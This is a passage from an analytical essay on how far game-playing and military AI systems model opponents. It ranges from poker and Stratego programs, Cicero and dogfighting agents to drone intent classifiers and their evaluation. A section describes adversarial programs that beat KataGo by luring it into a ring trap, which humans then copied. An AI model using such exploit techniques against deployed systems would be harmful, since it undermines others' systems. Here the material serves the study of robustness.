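| Ataraxos (2025) | Stratego | 16 graphics processors for a week, then 4 for four days | Under $8,000 |
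| Straka and colleagues' agent (2026) | Generals.io | 4 graphics processors for a week | – |

The figure for Libratus comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where its developers worked. The estimate for DeepNash relies on one developer's memory of the training time, but even a large error would leave Ataraxos hundreds of times cheaper. The richest laboratories are no longer the only ones that can afford superhuman play of this kind.

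### What the programs assume about a player

None of these programs builds a model of the particular person it is playing, but they do use some model of a player, as a simplified hand of poker shows.

Suppose a pot holds 100 chips and a man bets another 100. Both players know that he has a winning hand half the time and a losing hand otherwise. In equilibrium, he bets all his winning hands and bluffs with half his losing ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a bet is a bluff is 0.25 / (0.5 + 0.25), or one in three. His opponent must risk 100 chips to win 200, so she breaks even on average by calling, and in equilibrium she calls half the time.

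Her estimate of one in three is a belief about hidden cards, but it assumes he bluffs as often as an equilibrium player would. If this man never bluffs, the true figure is zero. Her strategy protects her even if her estimate is wrong, because calling half the time holds him to an average of at most 75 chips a hand, however often he bluffs.

According to Moravčík and colleagues, DeepStack doesn't even track which hands its opponent is likely to hold, and it doesn't need the opponent's actual bets to update its records. For each hand the opponent might have, it stores an upper limit on what he could expect to win, and it searches for a strategy that keeps him within those limits. Its calculations assume a hypothetical opponent who plays each hand as well as possible.

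Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's program for six-player poker, allows for opponents who change strategy. When it looks ahead, it lets each player choose among four strategies for continuing: the one from self-play, and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. This matters because an opponent can exploit a program that assumes their strategy is fixed. If a rock-paper-scissors program assumed that its opponent would always choose at random, playing rock every time would look as good as any other strategy, but a real opponent would soon switch to paper.

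DeepNash has no explicit opponent model, but its input includes the probability that each hidden enemy piece has each rank. The program calculates them by treating every arrangement the rules allow as equally likely, even those a sensible player would not choose. It also receives the same kind of probabilities for its own pieces, which show what any opponent could deduce about them but not what this particular opponent believes.

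That was enough for DeepNash to bluff. In one game, it chased an enemy Colonel with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if it were the top-ranking Marshal. The opponent brought up his Spy, the only piece that can capture a Marshal by attacking it, and lost it to the Scout. Perolat and colleagues call such moves "deception" for convenience. The network may have learned some internal representation of what opponents believe, but it doesn't need one to bluff. A bluff only has to improve the network's results on average across the ways an opponent might respond. A commander who lights campfires on an empty hill needs to know what the enemy believes to adjust the trick as it unfolds, but he could decide how often to try it from the possible gains and losses alone.

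Ataraxos comes closest to belief tracking. It has a separate network that estimates the opponent's hidden pieces from his moves, but Sokota and colleagues trained that network entirely on games Ataraxos played against itself. In effect, it estimates which pieces Ataraxos would have if it had made those moves. The program was rated 2095 when it sampled moves from its trained strategy without looking ahead. Its rating rose to 2148 when it looked ahead using beliefs suited to an opponent who moves at random, and to 2218 when it used the trained network instead. The margins of error of the last two ratings overlap slightly, so better beliefs probably help, but only modestly.

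Another variant had no limit on how far it could depart from the trained strategy when it looked ahead. Its rating fell to 1733, well below that of the version that didn't look ahead. It made the same error as the matcher who always shows heads. Sokota and colleagues explain that it exploited quirks of its imagined opponent that other opponents did not share.

### Why Diplomacy needs a model of people

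The guarantee fails once there are more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Spacing the players evenly is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many such equilibria because the whole pattern can rotate. If each player computes an equilibrium separately, their points probably won't be evenly spaced. To choose well, a player has to know which pattern the others have chosen.

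Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker without any such guarantee. Poker rules forbid players to form alliances, which probably helped.

In Diplomacy, seven players represent the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously, but their promises are not binding. Players rely on alliances because no power can get far without support from others, so their interests are partly shared. A program trained only by self-play learns conventions that its copies follow but people may not. In 2021, researchers at Meta found that a program trained this way, in a version of Diplomacy without negotiation, played a strategy incompatible with that of programs that had learned from human games. Scharre concludes more generally that agents for games like Diplomacy need human data.

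Meta's Cicero, which the company's researchers described in *Science* in 2022, learned from records of games between people. It predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversation so far. A planning procedure then shifted those predictions towards moves that served each player's interests, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. Cicero used the results to choose its own orders and write messages that fitted them.

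Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average, and finished in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. It mainly modelled how people in general play, but it also revised its predictions based on what its current partners wrote, and a program for two-player poker doesn't have to do either.

Ataraxos also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, but it played only with copies of itself. The copies automatically shared the same conventions, so the scores don't show how well Ataraxos would cooperate with a stranger.

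### Superhuman but exploitable

Even when two players have opposed interests, only an exact equilibrium strategy carries the guarantee, and learned strategies only approximate one. Moravčík and colleagues define a strategy's exploitability as how much worse it does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces the opponent best suited to beat it. Nobody can calculate this exactly for no-limit poker, but a simple search for weaknesses gives a minimum. For three leading programs from 2014 to 2016, that minimum was between 3,302 and 4,675 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who folded every hand would have lost 750. The same search found no weakness in DeepStack, though a better search might have.

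Go has no hidden information, and programs have long been better at it than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to escape. People then learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs.

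In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), a team with some of the same members tested three defences, including a different type of neural network and further training against attackers. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won roughly 80 to 90 per cent of their games against the defended programs, mostly with variations of the same trick.

The attackers succeeded by specialising in one opponent. This worked because KataGo would not change its play in response. They also had a great advantage over Niemeijer, since they could query KataGo's network while planning and play far more practice games than any person could. An enemy who captured the gun on the guards' roof and copied its software might have the same advantage.

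### When an opponent model improves play

Modelling opponents should be worthwhile if they vary widely and don't retaliate. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing four learning methods that model opponents with one that doesn't. It used four games: a simplified form of poker, a chase between predators and prey, a food-gathering game, and a football scenario with six opponents.

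The researchers' own method generally performed best. It combines predictions of the opponents' actions, what the opponents can see, future states of the game, and the learner's own future rewards, and it learns how much weight to give each. In the chase and the food-gathering game, the differences between methods generally grew as the researchers made the opponents more diverse.

Using a poor opponent model could produce a lower score than using none. One existing method represents an opponent's intention as a future state of the game. In the chase, the learner could see only part of the scene. When the researchers had done nothing to make the opponents diverse, this method scored lower in the chase than the learner with no opponent model.

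These results probably overstate the benefit of opponent modelling, because the opponents never tried to exploit the learner and kept to fixed strategies, as if the player who shows heads 70 per cent of the time could never switch. The researchers' method also had a memory of earlier moves, which the learner without an opponent model lacked, so memory may account for some of the difference.

A useful opponent model also doesn't have to identify anyone's purpose. In two of the four games, the component that contributed most was a prediction of the learner's own future rewards. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues call this a representation of intention, and it helped to identify which opponent the learner was facing. But it summarises how an opponent's behaviour will affect the learner's rewards, and two opponents with different aims could affect them in the same way.

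### The conditions for doing without

A machine can safely ignore who its opponent is if the sides are fixed, their interests are completely opposed, the rules are known, and its strategy is close to an equilibrium. A duel between two aircraft comes closer to meeting these conditions than most military situations do. Two governments in a nuclear crisis do not have completely opposed interests, because both lose if it leads to nuclear war.

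The rules matter because self-play requires a simulator. Ataraxos finished 163 million games in training, and Sokota and colleagues limit their claims about practical uses to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Scharre reports that every time the developer of the computer game Dota 2 added characters or items, the researchers behind the program OpenAI Five had to modify it by hand or train it again from the beginning. An enemy can introduce a new weapon without announcing it, and the guarantees of an equilibrium strategy no longer hold once the game has changed.

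The condition about fixed sides is the hardest for the guards to meet. A poker program never has to determine whether the other player is its opponent. But a hobbyist whose drone has strayed towards the building is not trying to defeat anyone, and the guards gain nothing by shooting it down. A strategy computed for a contest with attackers does not account for him. The guards could extend the game to include hobbyists, but they would then have to estimate how often hobbyists come near the building, how they fly, and what they do when they haven't heard a warning. That would again require a model of what the other person wants and believes.

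## What fast combat machines compute about an enemy

Once the guards have established that a drone is hostile, they only need to bring it down. They no longer have to consider whether a hobbyist might be flying it, so the task is much closer to a duel. Machines have won many such duels. How much they had to understand about their opponents depends on what information they received, what they represented about the other side, and what they produced from it.

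### Closing on a target

Sailors know that another ship is on a collision course if its bearing stays the same while it gets nearer. Missile designers use the same fact to cause a collision. A sensor in the missile's nose measures how fast the line of sight to the target is turning. If the line swings left, the missile turns left, and the faster the line swings, the harder the missile turns. Once the line stops swinging, the two will meet if they keep getting closer. Engineers call this method proportional navigation, and the Sidewinder missile used it as early as the 1950s.

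The missile computes its turn from the direction to the target and how fast that direction is changing. It represents nothing else about the target, so it would follow a bomber, a fleeing transport plane and a lost amateur pilot in the same way. It doesn't need to predict a swerve, because a swerve changes the direction to the target and the missile responds.

A movement forecast can also help a machine choose what to shoot at. Israel's Iron Dome system calculates where an incoming rocket will land and normally ignores one that will fall on open ground. This works because no one can steer an unguided rocket after launch, whereas the drone's operator can still turn the drone back at the fence.

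### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Aircraft in a dogfight respond to each other, so a pilot seems to need to work out more about the enemy than a missile does. In August 2020, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated dogfighting contest. According to *AI Versus Ace*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, an agent built by the contractor Heron Systems defeated programs from seven other companies, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset in all five rounds. Scharre gives the score as 15–0, but the usual figure is 5–0.

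The simulator gave the agent the exact position, speed and orientation of the other aircraft at every moment, and the agent used this information to produce commands for the controls. The information was unrealistically complete, because a real pilot has to judge distance by eye and loses sight of an opponent who gets behind him. The agent did not need a description of the pilot's aim, because both sides had the same aim.

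The agent's most effective move was a gunshot taken while the two aircraft raced towards each other. Pilot training forbids this shot because the aircraft could collide. Scharre reports that the agent learned it without being programmed to, and that one fighter pilot called such precise, split-second shots "almost impossible" for a human. A collision in a simulator kills nobody, so the agent had less reason than a human pilot to avoid one.

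These shots are good evidence of precision and quick reactions but poor evidence that the agent anticipated the pilot's decisions, since an opponent flying straight at the gun is unusually easy to predict. The network may still have learned something about how opponents tend to move. Researchers could test how much that helped by delaying the agent's reactions, making its aim less exact, and giving it only what a pilot can see from a cockpit. If it still won, anticipation would be a better explanation.

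OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a computer game of team combat, ran with a 200-millisecond delay to match human reaction times. Scharre writes that it still countered attacks faster than people could react. Its separate agents also timed joint attacks precisely enough to do only the damage needed. Even with the delay, it had large advantages in precision and coordination. It could also see the whole map at once, while people have to look at one part at a time.

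After playing DeepMind's AlphaStar at StarCraft II, another war game, a professional player said he had realised how much his own play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. His model of how people respond under pressure was less useful against an opponent that rarely made careless mistakes, whether or not that opponent modelled him.

The scholars Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay objected to treating AlphaDogfight as evidence about war, pointing out that a simpler threat fooled the AI after it had become too used to complex ones. Hunter and Bowen (2023) endorse this objection in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*. It resembles a familiar complaint about computer-controlled pilots in flight simulators, which Hunt describes in *Artificial Intelligence and air combat*. Players find these pilots worse in general but unfairly good at specific things.

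### From the simulator to the air

DARPA and the US Air Force moved from simulation to a real aircraft with the X-62A, a modified F-16. AI agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other in nose-to-nose passes. DARPA did not say who won. It said that the safety pilots on board, who could switch the AI off, never had to do so during the dogfights.

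The flights are strong evidence that control learned in a simulator can work in a real aircraft, where the air is turbulent and a mistake can kill someone. Without a score, the flights provide little evidence about whether the agents outfought the human pilot, and even less about whether they anticipated his moves.

In three flights in May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the defence company Helsing let an AI agent called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter in combat beyond visual range. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot on board when to fire. One of the flights was against a real Gripen. In December 2025, an uncrewed Boeing MQ-28 working with crewed aircraft in Australia shot down a target drone with a missile. This showed that the aircraft, its sensors and the missile could work together, but it didn't test them against an opponent trying to win.

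Long-range combat is a better place to look for anticipation. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that pilots have more detailed information about an enemy at close range and may have incomplete information at greater distances. At long range, a pilot may have to judge whether the enemy has detected him, which is a question about what the enemy believes. The Gripen test was at long range, but the companies' announcement described what Centaur did with the aircraft, which doesn't reveal how it represented the other pilot.

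Selmonaj and colleagues built their own simulation for close combat, and its parts are easier to inspect. The aircraft fly at a constant altitude and have perfect information. One type is more agile and carries rockets. The other turns more slowly, but its cannon has a range of 4.5 kilometres, compared with 2 kilometres for the first type's cannon. Each type has one learned policy for fighting and another for escaping. A separate "commander" program selects which policy each aircraft uses as the mission develops.

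Even this commander has a narrow task. Suppose an enemy aircraft flies low and slowly, as if damaged, to lure a pursuer over a hidden missile battery. The fighting policy might be excellent at shooting the aircraft down, but the commander would have to infer why it was flying that way. The commander would never have to learn to do this in a simulation with perfect information.

### Racing without watching the opponent

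Drone racing is a cleaner test of what a machine can do without anticipating anyone. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel described in *Nature* a drone called Swift, which won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift used an onboard camera and motion sensors to calculate its position relative to the gates, and its neural network converted this into commands for thrust and rotation.

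Swift represented nothing about the other drone. It had learned to complete the course as fast as possible and had no information about whether it was ahead. Its advantages were in controlling its own drone. It responded to sensor input in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert human, and it flew tighter turns.

Ignoring the opponent put Swift at a disadvantage. The researchers noted that it could take too much risk when leading and too little when behind, whereas a human pilot can adjust. Of its ten defeats, four came from colliding with the human's drone, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower. A forecast of the other drone's movement might have prevented some of the collisions between the two, and Swift would not have needed to infer the opponent's purpose, which is obvious in a race.

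Swift's sensors made the contest fairer than AlphaDogfight, but its developers trained it for one course they had measured in advance. A drone hunting another drone would have no gates to follow, and its opponent could choose the route.

### An "intent prediction module"

Fu and Yang (2026), in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, argue that earlier programs respond only to what an enemy is currently doing and cannot infer its intentions. They claim that their own program can infer them. In their simulation, a reconnaissance drone must reach a target area without being intercepted by any of five enemy drones. The map is a flat square, 10 kilometres on each side.

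The module is a neural network with a memory for sequences. It works in three steps:

1. It takes in the enemy's recent positions, speeds and headings.
2. It compresses them into a list of numbers, which the paper calls "abstract intent features".
3. It outputs the enemy's predicted position and heading at the next moment.

The module is trained to reduce the average squared distance between the predicted and actual states. It isn't trained to identify whether an enemy is patrolling, searching or attacking. Despite its name, it therefore forecasts movement, whereas some military classifiers assign a purpose to behaviour. The module's intermediate list of numbers might contain information about purpose, but the researchers didn't test for it.

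The forecast goes to one of three learned agents. One specialises in flying directly to the target, one in avoiding detection, and one in escaping after the enemy has locked on to the drone. Only the agent that avoids detection receives the forecast. Each agent calculates the advantage of every available action:

advantage = value of taking this action − value of the present situation

The system selects the action with the highest advantage, whichever agent proposed it. Fu and Yang tested the complete system against four alternatives, including one with the three agents but no forecast.

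| Method | Missions completed | Average exposure to the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| One learned agent | 64% | 1.56 |
| Route optimisation | 69% | 1.87 |
| Game-theory planner | 77% | 1.41 |
| Three agents, no forecast | 80% | 1.15 |
| Three agents with forecast | 88% | 0.24 |

Dividing the work among three agents accounts for 16 percentage points of the improvement over a single agent, and the forecast for only 8. The researchers report 50 runs for each method, so the forecast added four successes, raising the total from 40 to 44. If the versions with and without the forecast were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about a third of the time.

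The fall in exposure from 1.15 to 0.24 is much larger and fits the purpose of a forecast, which is to help the drone turn away before an enemy sees it. But the paper describes this figure as a count in one place and a time in seconds in another. Some numbers also don't fit the stated design of 50 runs, since a success rate of 69 per cent would mean 34.5 successes and an average count of 1.15 would mean 57.5 exposures. The forecast probably helped the drone stay hidden, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

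A simpler forecast might have helped as much. The agents already receive each enemy's position and velocity, which are enough to calculate its next position if it holds its course. The network can improve on this calculation when an enemy is turning, because its input includes the earlier part of the turn. Fu and Yang didn't compare the two methods. They report that the network's predictions were 80.2 per cent accurate, but don't say how close a prediction had to be to count as right.

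The simulation also gives the drone advantages in speed and detection range. It flies at 25 metres a second and its enemies at 15, so it can outrun any of them. It can detect them from 2 kilometres away, while they can detect it only from 1.5. Even if the two fly straight at each other at these speeds, the drone has 12.5 seconds after detecting an enemy before the enemy can detect it.

The enemies patrol until they detect the drone and then intercept it according to a fixed rule. In one case the paper describes, four of them approach in a blocking formation and the drone "detects the enemy's tactical intentions" before escaping through a gap. To find the gap, the drone only needs to predict where the four will be next. Whether an enemy knows about the drone depends only on whether they are less than 1.5 kilometres apart, although a real enemy could pretend not to have seen it.

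The comparison with the game-theory planner is similarly limited. That planner assumes rational opponents, and its minimax strategy helps little against enemies that never look for a weakness. A forecaster that learns the one fixed rule these enemies follow has the advantage until somebody changes the rule.

### Drones in the field

Drones in war mostly use autonomy for a simpler purpose. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot during the final approach. With terminal guidance, the pilot finds and marks a target on screen, and software then follows the object in the camera image and steers the drone towards it. The software represents where the object is and sometimes what type of object it is.

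Autonomous navigation makes a large difference without any insight into the enemy. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that it raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These figures are estimates, not the results of a controlled trial, but an increase is still convincing because jamming the radio link cannot stop a drone that no longer needs it.

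Software can also search for objects of a given type instead of waiting for a pilot to mark one. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been capable of attacking without a data connection to their operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen a person to attack without human involvement, or that anyone had died that way, although newspapers described the Kargu-2s as killer drones that hunted fighters down. Such an attack would have required a drone to recognise and follow a type of object, but not to work out what anyone meant to do.

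In these accounts, the best-documented autonomous functions of fielded drones are navigation, recognition and pursuit, though the accounts don't rule out more advanced ones. Drone software changes quickly, so accounts from 2025 may be out of date in late 2026. Manufacturers also have reasons to exaggerate what they sell, and armies have reasons to conceal what they use. A high hit rate would not be enough evidence that a fielded drone infers intentions.

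### Is tactics a safe place for machines?

These machines seem to support Payne's prediction, in his post on mission command, that AI aircraft would beat the best human pilots by manoeuvring more sharply and reacting "faster and less predictably". A War on the Rocks review of *I, Warbot* concludes that armed forces should consider AI only where it adds value, "in tactics, not in strategy".

Hunter and Bowen, then both at the University of Leicester, reject this division. They argue that AI is of limited use in command at both levels because machine learning is inductive: it predicts from earlier observations. In their view, war demands abductive reasoning, which looks for an explanation of incomplete evidence, and neither more data nor more computing power can turn induction into abduction.

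Suppose drones approach the guarded building on three nights and turn back at the fence each time. Induction predicts that a fourth drone will turn back too. On the fourth night, a van parks near the gate ten minutes before the drone appears. A guard might suspect that the earlier flights were meant to measure his response, and that this one is meant to keep him looking at the sky while the van's passengers act. He has never seen such an attack, but the idea explains both the van and the drones. Even a small tactical situation like this, with one building and a few people, can be unsafe to leave to a machine that can only extend a pattern.

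The disagreement is partly an old one about tactics. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a systematic review, contrasts the nineteenth-century theorists Carl von Clausewitz and Antoine-Henri Jomini. Clausewitz stressed the psychology of war, which makes tactics an art, while Jomini took a more probabilistic approach, which makes tactics closer to a science. Hunter and Bowen, who draw heavily on Clausewitz, accuse Payne of inconsistency for describing some aspects of war as "less bounded" and later calling war itself unbounded. If no part of war has fixed boundaries, success in a bounded game can't show that machines have mastered any part of it.

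Hunter and Bowen say that even two writers who had insisted "AlphaGo ain't warfare" were not pessimistic enough, because they still seemed to grant AI some tactical skill. The biggest obstacle Hunter and Bowen identify is undecidability, which means that no procedure can solve every case of a problem, however long it runs. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complex enough to contain such problems. But a machine that can't solve every case may still handle ordinary ones well, and human commanders face the same limit.

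The argument about abduction is stronger, though it proves less than they claim. An inverse planner weighs competing explanations of what someone did, so a machine can do part of abductive reasoning. It has trouble thinking of an explanation that nobody put on its list, which is the part that matters most in the case of the van. Language models can propose explanations, but we need experiments, rather than a definition of machine learning, to find out whether they propose good ones in unfamiliar situations.

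Hunter and Bowen's argument is also about command decisions. A missile that turns to keep its line of sight to the target from swinging is not making a command decision, and neither is a drone following a tank that its pilot has marked. Their argument therefore neither conflicts with evidence that machines do these things well nor gives a reason to doubt it.

### Which tasks each side gets right

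Payne is right about tasks where somebody has already identified the opponent, success is easy to measure, and the result depends on a few seconds of control. Interception, terminal guidance and close gunfights between aircraft are all tasks of this kind, although in the published results on gunfights, a machine beats a person only in simulation. Speed and precision explain most of these successes, and movement forecasts probably help when the enemy manoeuvres.

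Hunter and Bowen are right about tasks where the evidence is ambiguous and the enemy may have arranged it, as with the limping aircraft and the van at the gate. An abandoned truck can likewise mean that the enemy has fled or that he wants soldiers to stop beside it. Machines can struggle even when no one is trying to deceive them. Scharre reports that when OpenAI let spectators choose a poor set of characters for its Dota 2 team, the agents kept using their familiar tactics, which no longer suited the team. He also notes that agents in such games rely on their skill in small fights, perhaps at the expense of longer-term planning.

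Neither side emphasises that some tactical tasks are physically difficult for robots. Robots still struggle to perceive rough ground, cross it and handle objects, so one that understood an enemy perfectly might still be unable to follow him up a broken staircase. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* argues that the tactical level is probably the hardest one at which to use AI dynamically, with aerial munitions as an exception. It quotes the military analyst Jack Watling, who thinks autonomous systems are unlikely to match the complex movements of an infantry section in the foreseeable future.

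A single engagement can involve both tasks. Shooting down the drone at the fence is a control problem, but deciding whether to shoot is not. The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, draws a similar distinction. According to the foreword, an advantage will come from systems that expose uncertainty and encourage people to question it, rather than from replacing judgement with faster computation.

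Payne thought some tactical decisions involve more than control. In the post on mission command, he imagined a machine in combat that must either sacrifice a friendly soldier or kill two other people, who are probably civilians. He called this an ethical problem and offered no solution. He thought a machine should sometimes wait for human guidance, because losing a robot through the delay is better than killing people by mistake.

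## Military systems that classify an enemy's intention

Fu and Yang's "intent prediction module" forecast only where an enemy drone would be next. Other researchers have built programs that name a purpose, such as attack, feint or retreat. The guards could use such a program to help decide whether to shoot, not only where to aim. Most of these programs are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort new cases into fixed categories. Their developers often report accuracy above 90 per cent. The significance of such a figure depends on where the labels came from and how much the test flights differed from the training flights.

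### How one classifier works

Teng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets*, describe a typical example from China's Air Force Engineering University. It observes an enemy aircraft in close combat between drones and chooses among seven intentions: surveillance, reconnaissance, feint, attack, penetration (slipping through defences), retreat and electronic jamming. It works as follows:

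1. Every half-second, it records 16 features. These include the altitude, speed and acceleration of both aircraft, the distance and angles between them, a rating of each aircraft's combat ability, the current manoeuvre, and whether radars and jammers are on.
2. It converts the features to numbers between 0 and 1 and groups 12 consecutive readings, about six seconds of flight, into one sample.
3. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one reading to the next, processes the sample both forwards and backwards.
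4. An attention layer gives more weight to the readings that help most in telling the intentions apart.
5. The last layer gives each of the seven intentions a probability, and the program reports the most probable one.

The researchers trained the network on 8,000 samples from a combat simulation and tested it on another 2,000. It labelled 90.5 per cent of them correctly. Two older networks that were not designed for sequences scored about 80 per cent, so following an aircraft over several seconds probably works better than judging it at a single moment.

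Teng and colleagues trained a second network to forecast each feature's next value from the previous eight. Using the forecast in place of the twelfth reading gave the answer half a second sooner, with 89.7 per cent accuracy. When they predicted two steps (one second) ahead, the forecasting errors accumulated and accuracy fell to about 70 per cent.

An overall accuracy can hide large differences between categories, so researchers also report two figures for each one:

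recall = cases of the category that the classifier found / all cases of the category

precision = correct uses of the label / all uses of the label

The version that predicted half a second ahead missed about one attack in eleven (a recall of 90.6 per cent), and more than one in six of its "attack" labels were wrong (a precision of 82.3 per cent). The classifier mainly confused attacks with feints, and surveillance with reconnaissance.

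### What the labels record

A computer generated the labels by applying rules to the simulated flights, and experts corrected the ambiguous cases. No pilots were asked what they intended. The network's accuracy of 90.5 per cent therefore means that it agreed with these labels on about 1,810 of the 2,000 test samples.

Suppose one rule labelled every low, fast approach with the jammer on as an attack, and the network learned this rule perfectly. If real enemy pilots also flew that way when they were only testing the defences, the network would misclassify those flights as attacks. It would still get a perfect score, because the answers used to score it came from the same rule.

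A pilot making a feint wants it to look like an attack. It differs from a real attack in what he plans to do next and what he wants his enemy to believe. If a rule identifies feints by something visible within six seconds, the data will contain only feints with that sign, which a skilled pilot would try not to give. The classifier's recall of 85.4 per cent for feints is therefore weak evidence that it would recognise a skilled pilot's feint.

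Perrusquía, Guo and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Uncovering drone intentions using control physics informed machine learning* that intentions are often unobservable, so researchers infer observable categories as a proxy. A proxy can be useful if it usually matches the real purpose. To check this, researchers would need real flights whose purpose became known later, for example from captured orders or interviews with pilots.

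Teng and colleagues also measured accuracy in a way that somewhat favoured their classifier. They tested it throughout 200 rounds of training and reported the highest score. They split the data 8 to 2 and describe no attempt to keep particular kinds of attack out of the training set. The score therefore may not reflect how well the classifier would handle a kind of attack that nobody has recorded, which an enemy may well use next.

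### Flight patterns the classifier has not seen

*AeroIntent* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test much closer to the guards' problem. It simulates a fixed station watching a drone near a guarded building. The drone has one of five intentions: transit, reconnaissance (circling or lingering to observe), probe, strike or escape.

The researchers wrote 22 flight programs, each for one of these purposes, and ran every program in three landscapes with 15 combinations of drone and load, producing 990 flights. Each flight is labeled with the purpose its program was written to serve, which is better than inferring the label from the track. But the flights still reflect a programmer's idea of how a probing drone, for example, would fly.

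For each test, Chen and colleagues set aside one whole program per intention, so that no system had trained on the flight patterns it had to classify. They repeated this with three selections of programs and averaged the results. Random guessing would have scored 20 per cent.

The best system, AeroMIR, was correct 71.6 per cent of the time. It is a small language model that can also process images, which the researchers trained further for this task. It receives 30 radar readings, one camera image, definitions of the five intentions, and calculated descriptions such as how directly the drone is flying and how fast it is approaching.

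The runner-up, which scored 67.9 per cent, was adapted from a design that Teng, Song and Guo (2021), in *Attention-TCN-BiGRU*, had reported as up to 94.6 per cent accurate on their own data. Another design fell further, from the 98.3 per cent that Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Attention-Enhanced Contrastive BiLSTM for UAV Intention Recognition Under Information Uncertainty* to 49.8 per cent for the version that Chen and colleagues adapted.

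These results are not directly comparable. The 2021 design originally used 12 features, including whether the aircraft's radar was on and a rating of public opinion, but in the new test it received only position and velocity. It also had 576 training flights instead of 8,400 training samples, and different categories to choose from. Unfamiliar flight patterns probably caused part of the fall, but it is unclear how much. Training the same design on a random split of the 990 flights would help to separate the causes.

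The table gives the percentage recall for each intention. The figures for escape follow from the overall accuracy, because each test contained equal numbers of all five intentions.

| Intention | AeroMIR | Adapted 2021 design |
|---|---|---|
| Transit | 94 | 76 |
| Reconnaissance | 72 | 99 |
| Probe | 24 | 3 |
| Strike | 94 | 89 |
| Escape | 73 | 73 |

Across the three tests, AeroMIR correctly classified 33 of 135 probes, and the 2021 design correctly classified 4. Guards who relied on AeroMIR would be warned of most strikes but would seldom learn that an approaching drone was only testing their reactions. They might shoot at a drone that was about to turn back if the system classified the probe as a strike, or fail to realise that someone was preparing an attack if it classified the probe as a transit.

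The probes were hard to classify partly because there were only three programs for them. One was set aside for the test and another for tuning, so each system had to learn what a probe looks like from a single flight pattern. More examples might raise the figure a good deal, but the guards could easily have seen an enemy probe their defences in only one way.

Researchers often combine precision and recall in a single figure called F1:

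F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. If the 2021 design had been right every time it used the label "probe", its F1 for probes would still have been only about 6 per cent, because it missed nearly all the probes. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the categories, weighted equally, so a system can't make up for ignoring a rare category by doing well on a common one. AeroMIR's macro-F1 was 69.8 per cent and the 2021 design's was 62.1.

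Those figures are for complete flights, but the guards need an answer while the drone is still approaching. The next table gives the macro-F1 when the systems had only the first part of the radar track.

| Share of the track | AeroMIR | Adapted 2021 design |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44 | 47 |
| 50% | 59 | 53 |
| 75% | 67 | 57 |
| 100% | 70 | 62 |

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because early in a flight the drone may not yet have done anything that reveals its purpose.

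### A bomb that proves nothing

The simulation paired each of the five intentions equally often with each load, so a drone crossing the area was as likely to carry a bomb as a drone on a strike. This prevents a system from scoring well just by recognising bombs, but it also removes evidence that real guards would have, because few drones on innocent journeys carry bombs.

It may also explain a poor result for a general-purpose language model. *Enhancing Low-Altitude Airspace Security* (2025) describes a simulation in which friendly drones observe other drones with cameras and radar, then send each one's load, position and velocity to a language model in the cloud, which judges what the drone is likely to do. Chen and colleagues tried a similar design, using a smaller model with no training for the task. They gave it each drone's true load, and it scored 20.2 per cent, about the same as guessing.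 A model that treated every armed drone as being on a strike would be wrong about four-fifths of them in this test. The result is therefore poor evidence of how a larger model would do with realistic loads.

### When the simulation is too easy

A high score may also mean that the simulated categories were easy to separate. Bayizere (2026) checked for this in *DroneShield-AI*. His classifier sorts 30-second stretches of simulated flight into six categories, from civilian delivery to swarm attack, and was correct 94.9 per cent of the time. A simple method that used only eight summary statistics scored 89.9 per cent on the same stretches and up to 100 per cent on whole flights. For groups of drones, the simple method scored 99.5 per cent, slightly better than the neural network's 98.5 per cent.

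These comparisons make the headline figure much less impressive, though the network had an advantage when Bayizere made the observations noisier. *A BiLSTM+Attention Method for Predicting the Intentions of Air Combat Targets* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 96.6 per cent for simulated combat between two pairs of aircraft, but this is hard to judge without a similar baseline.

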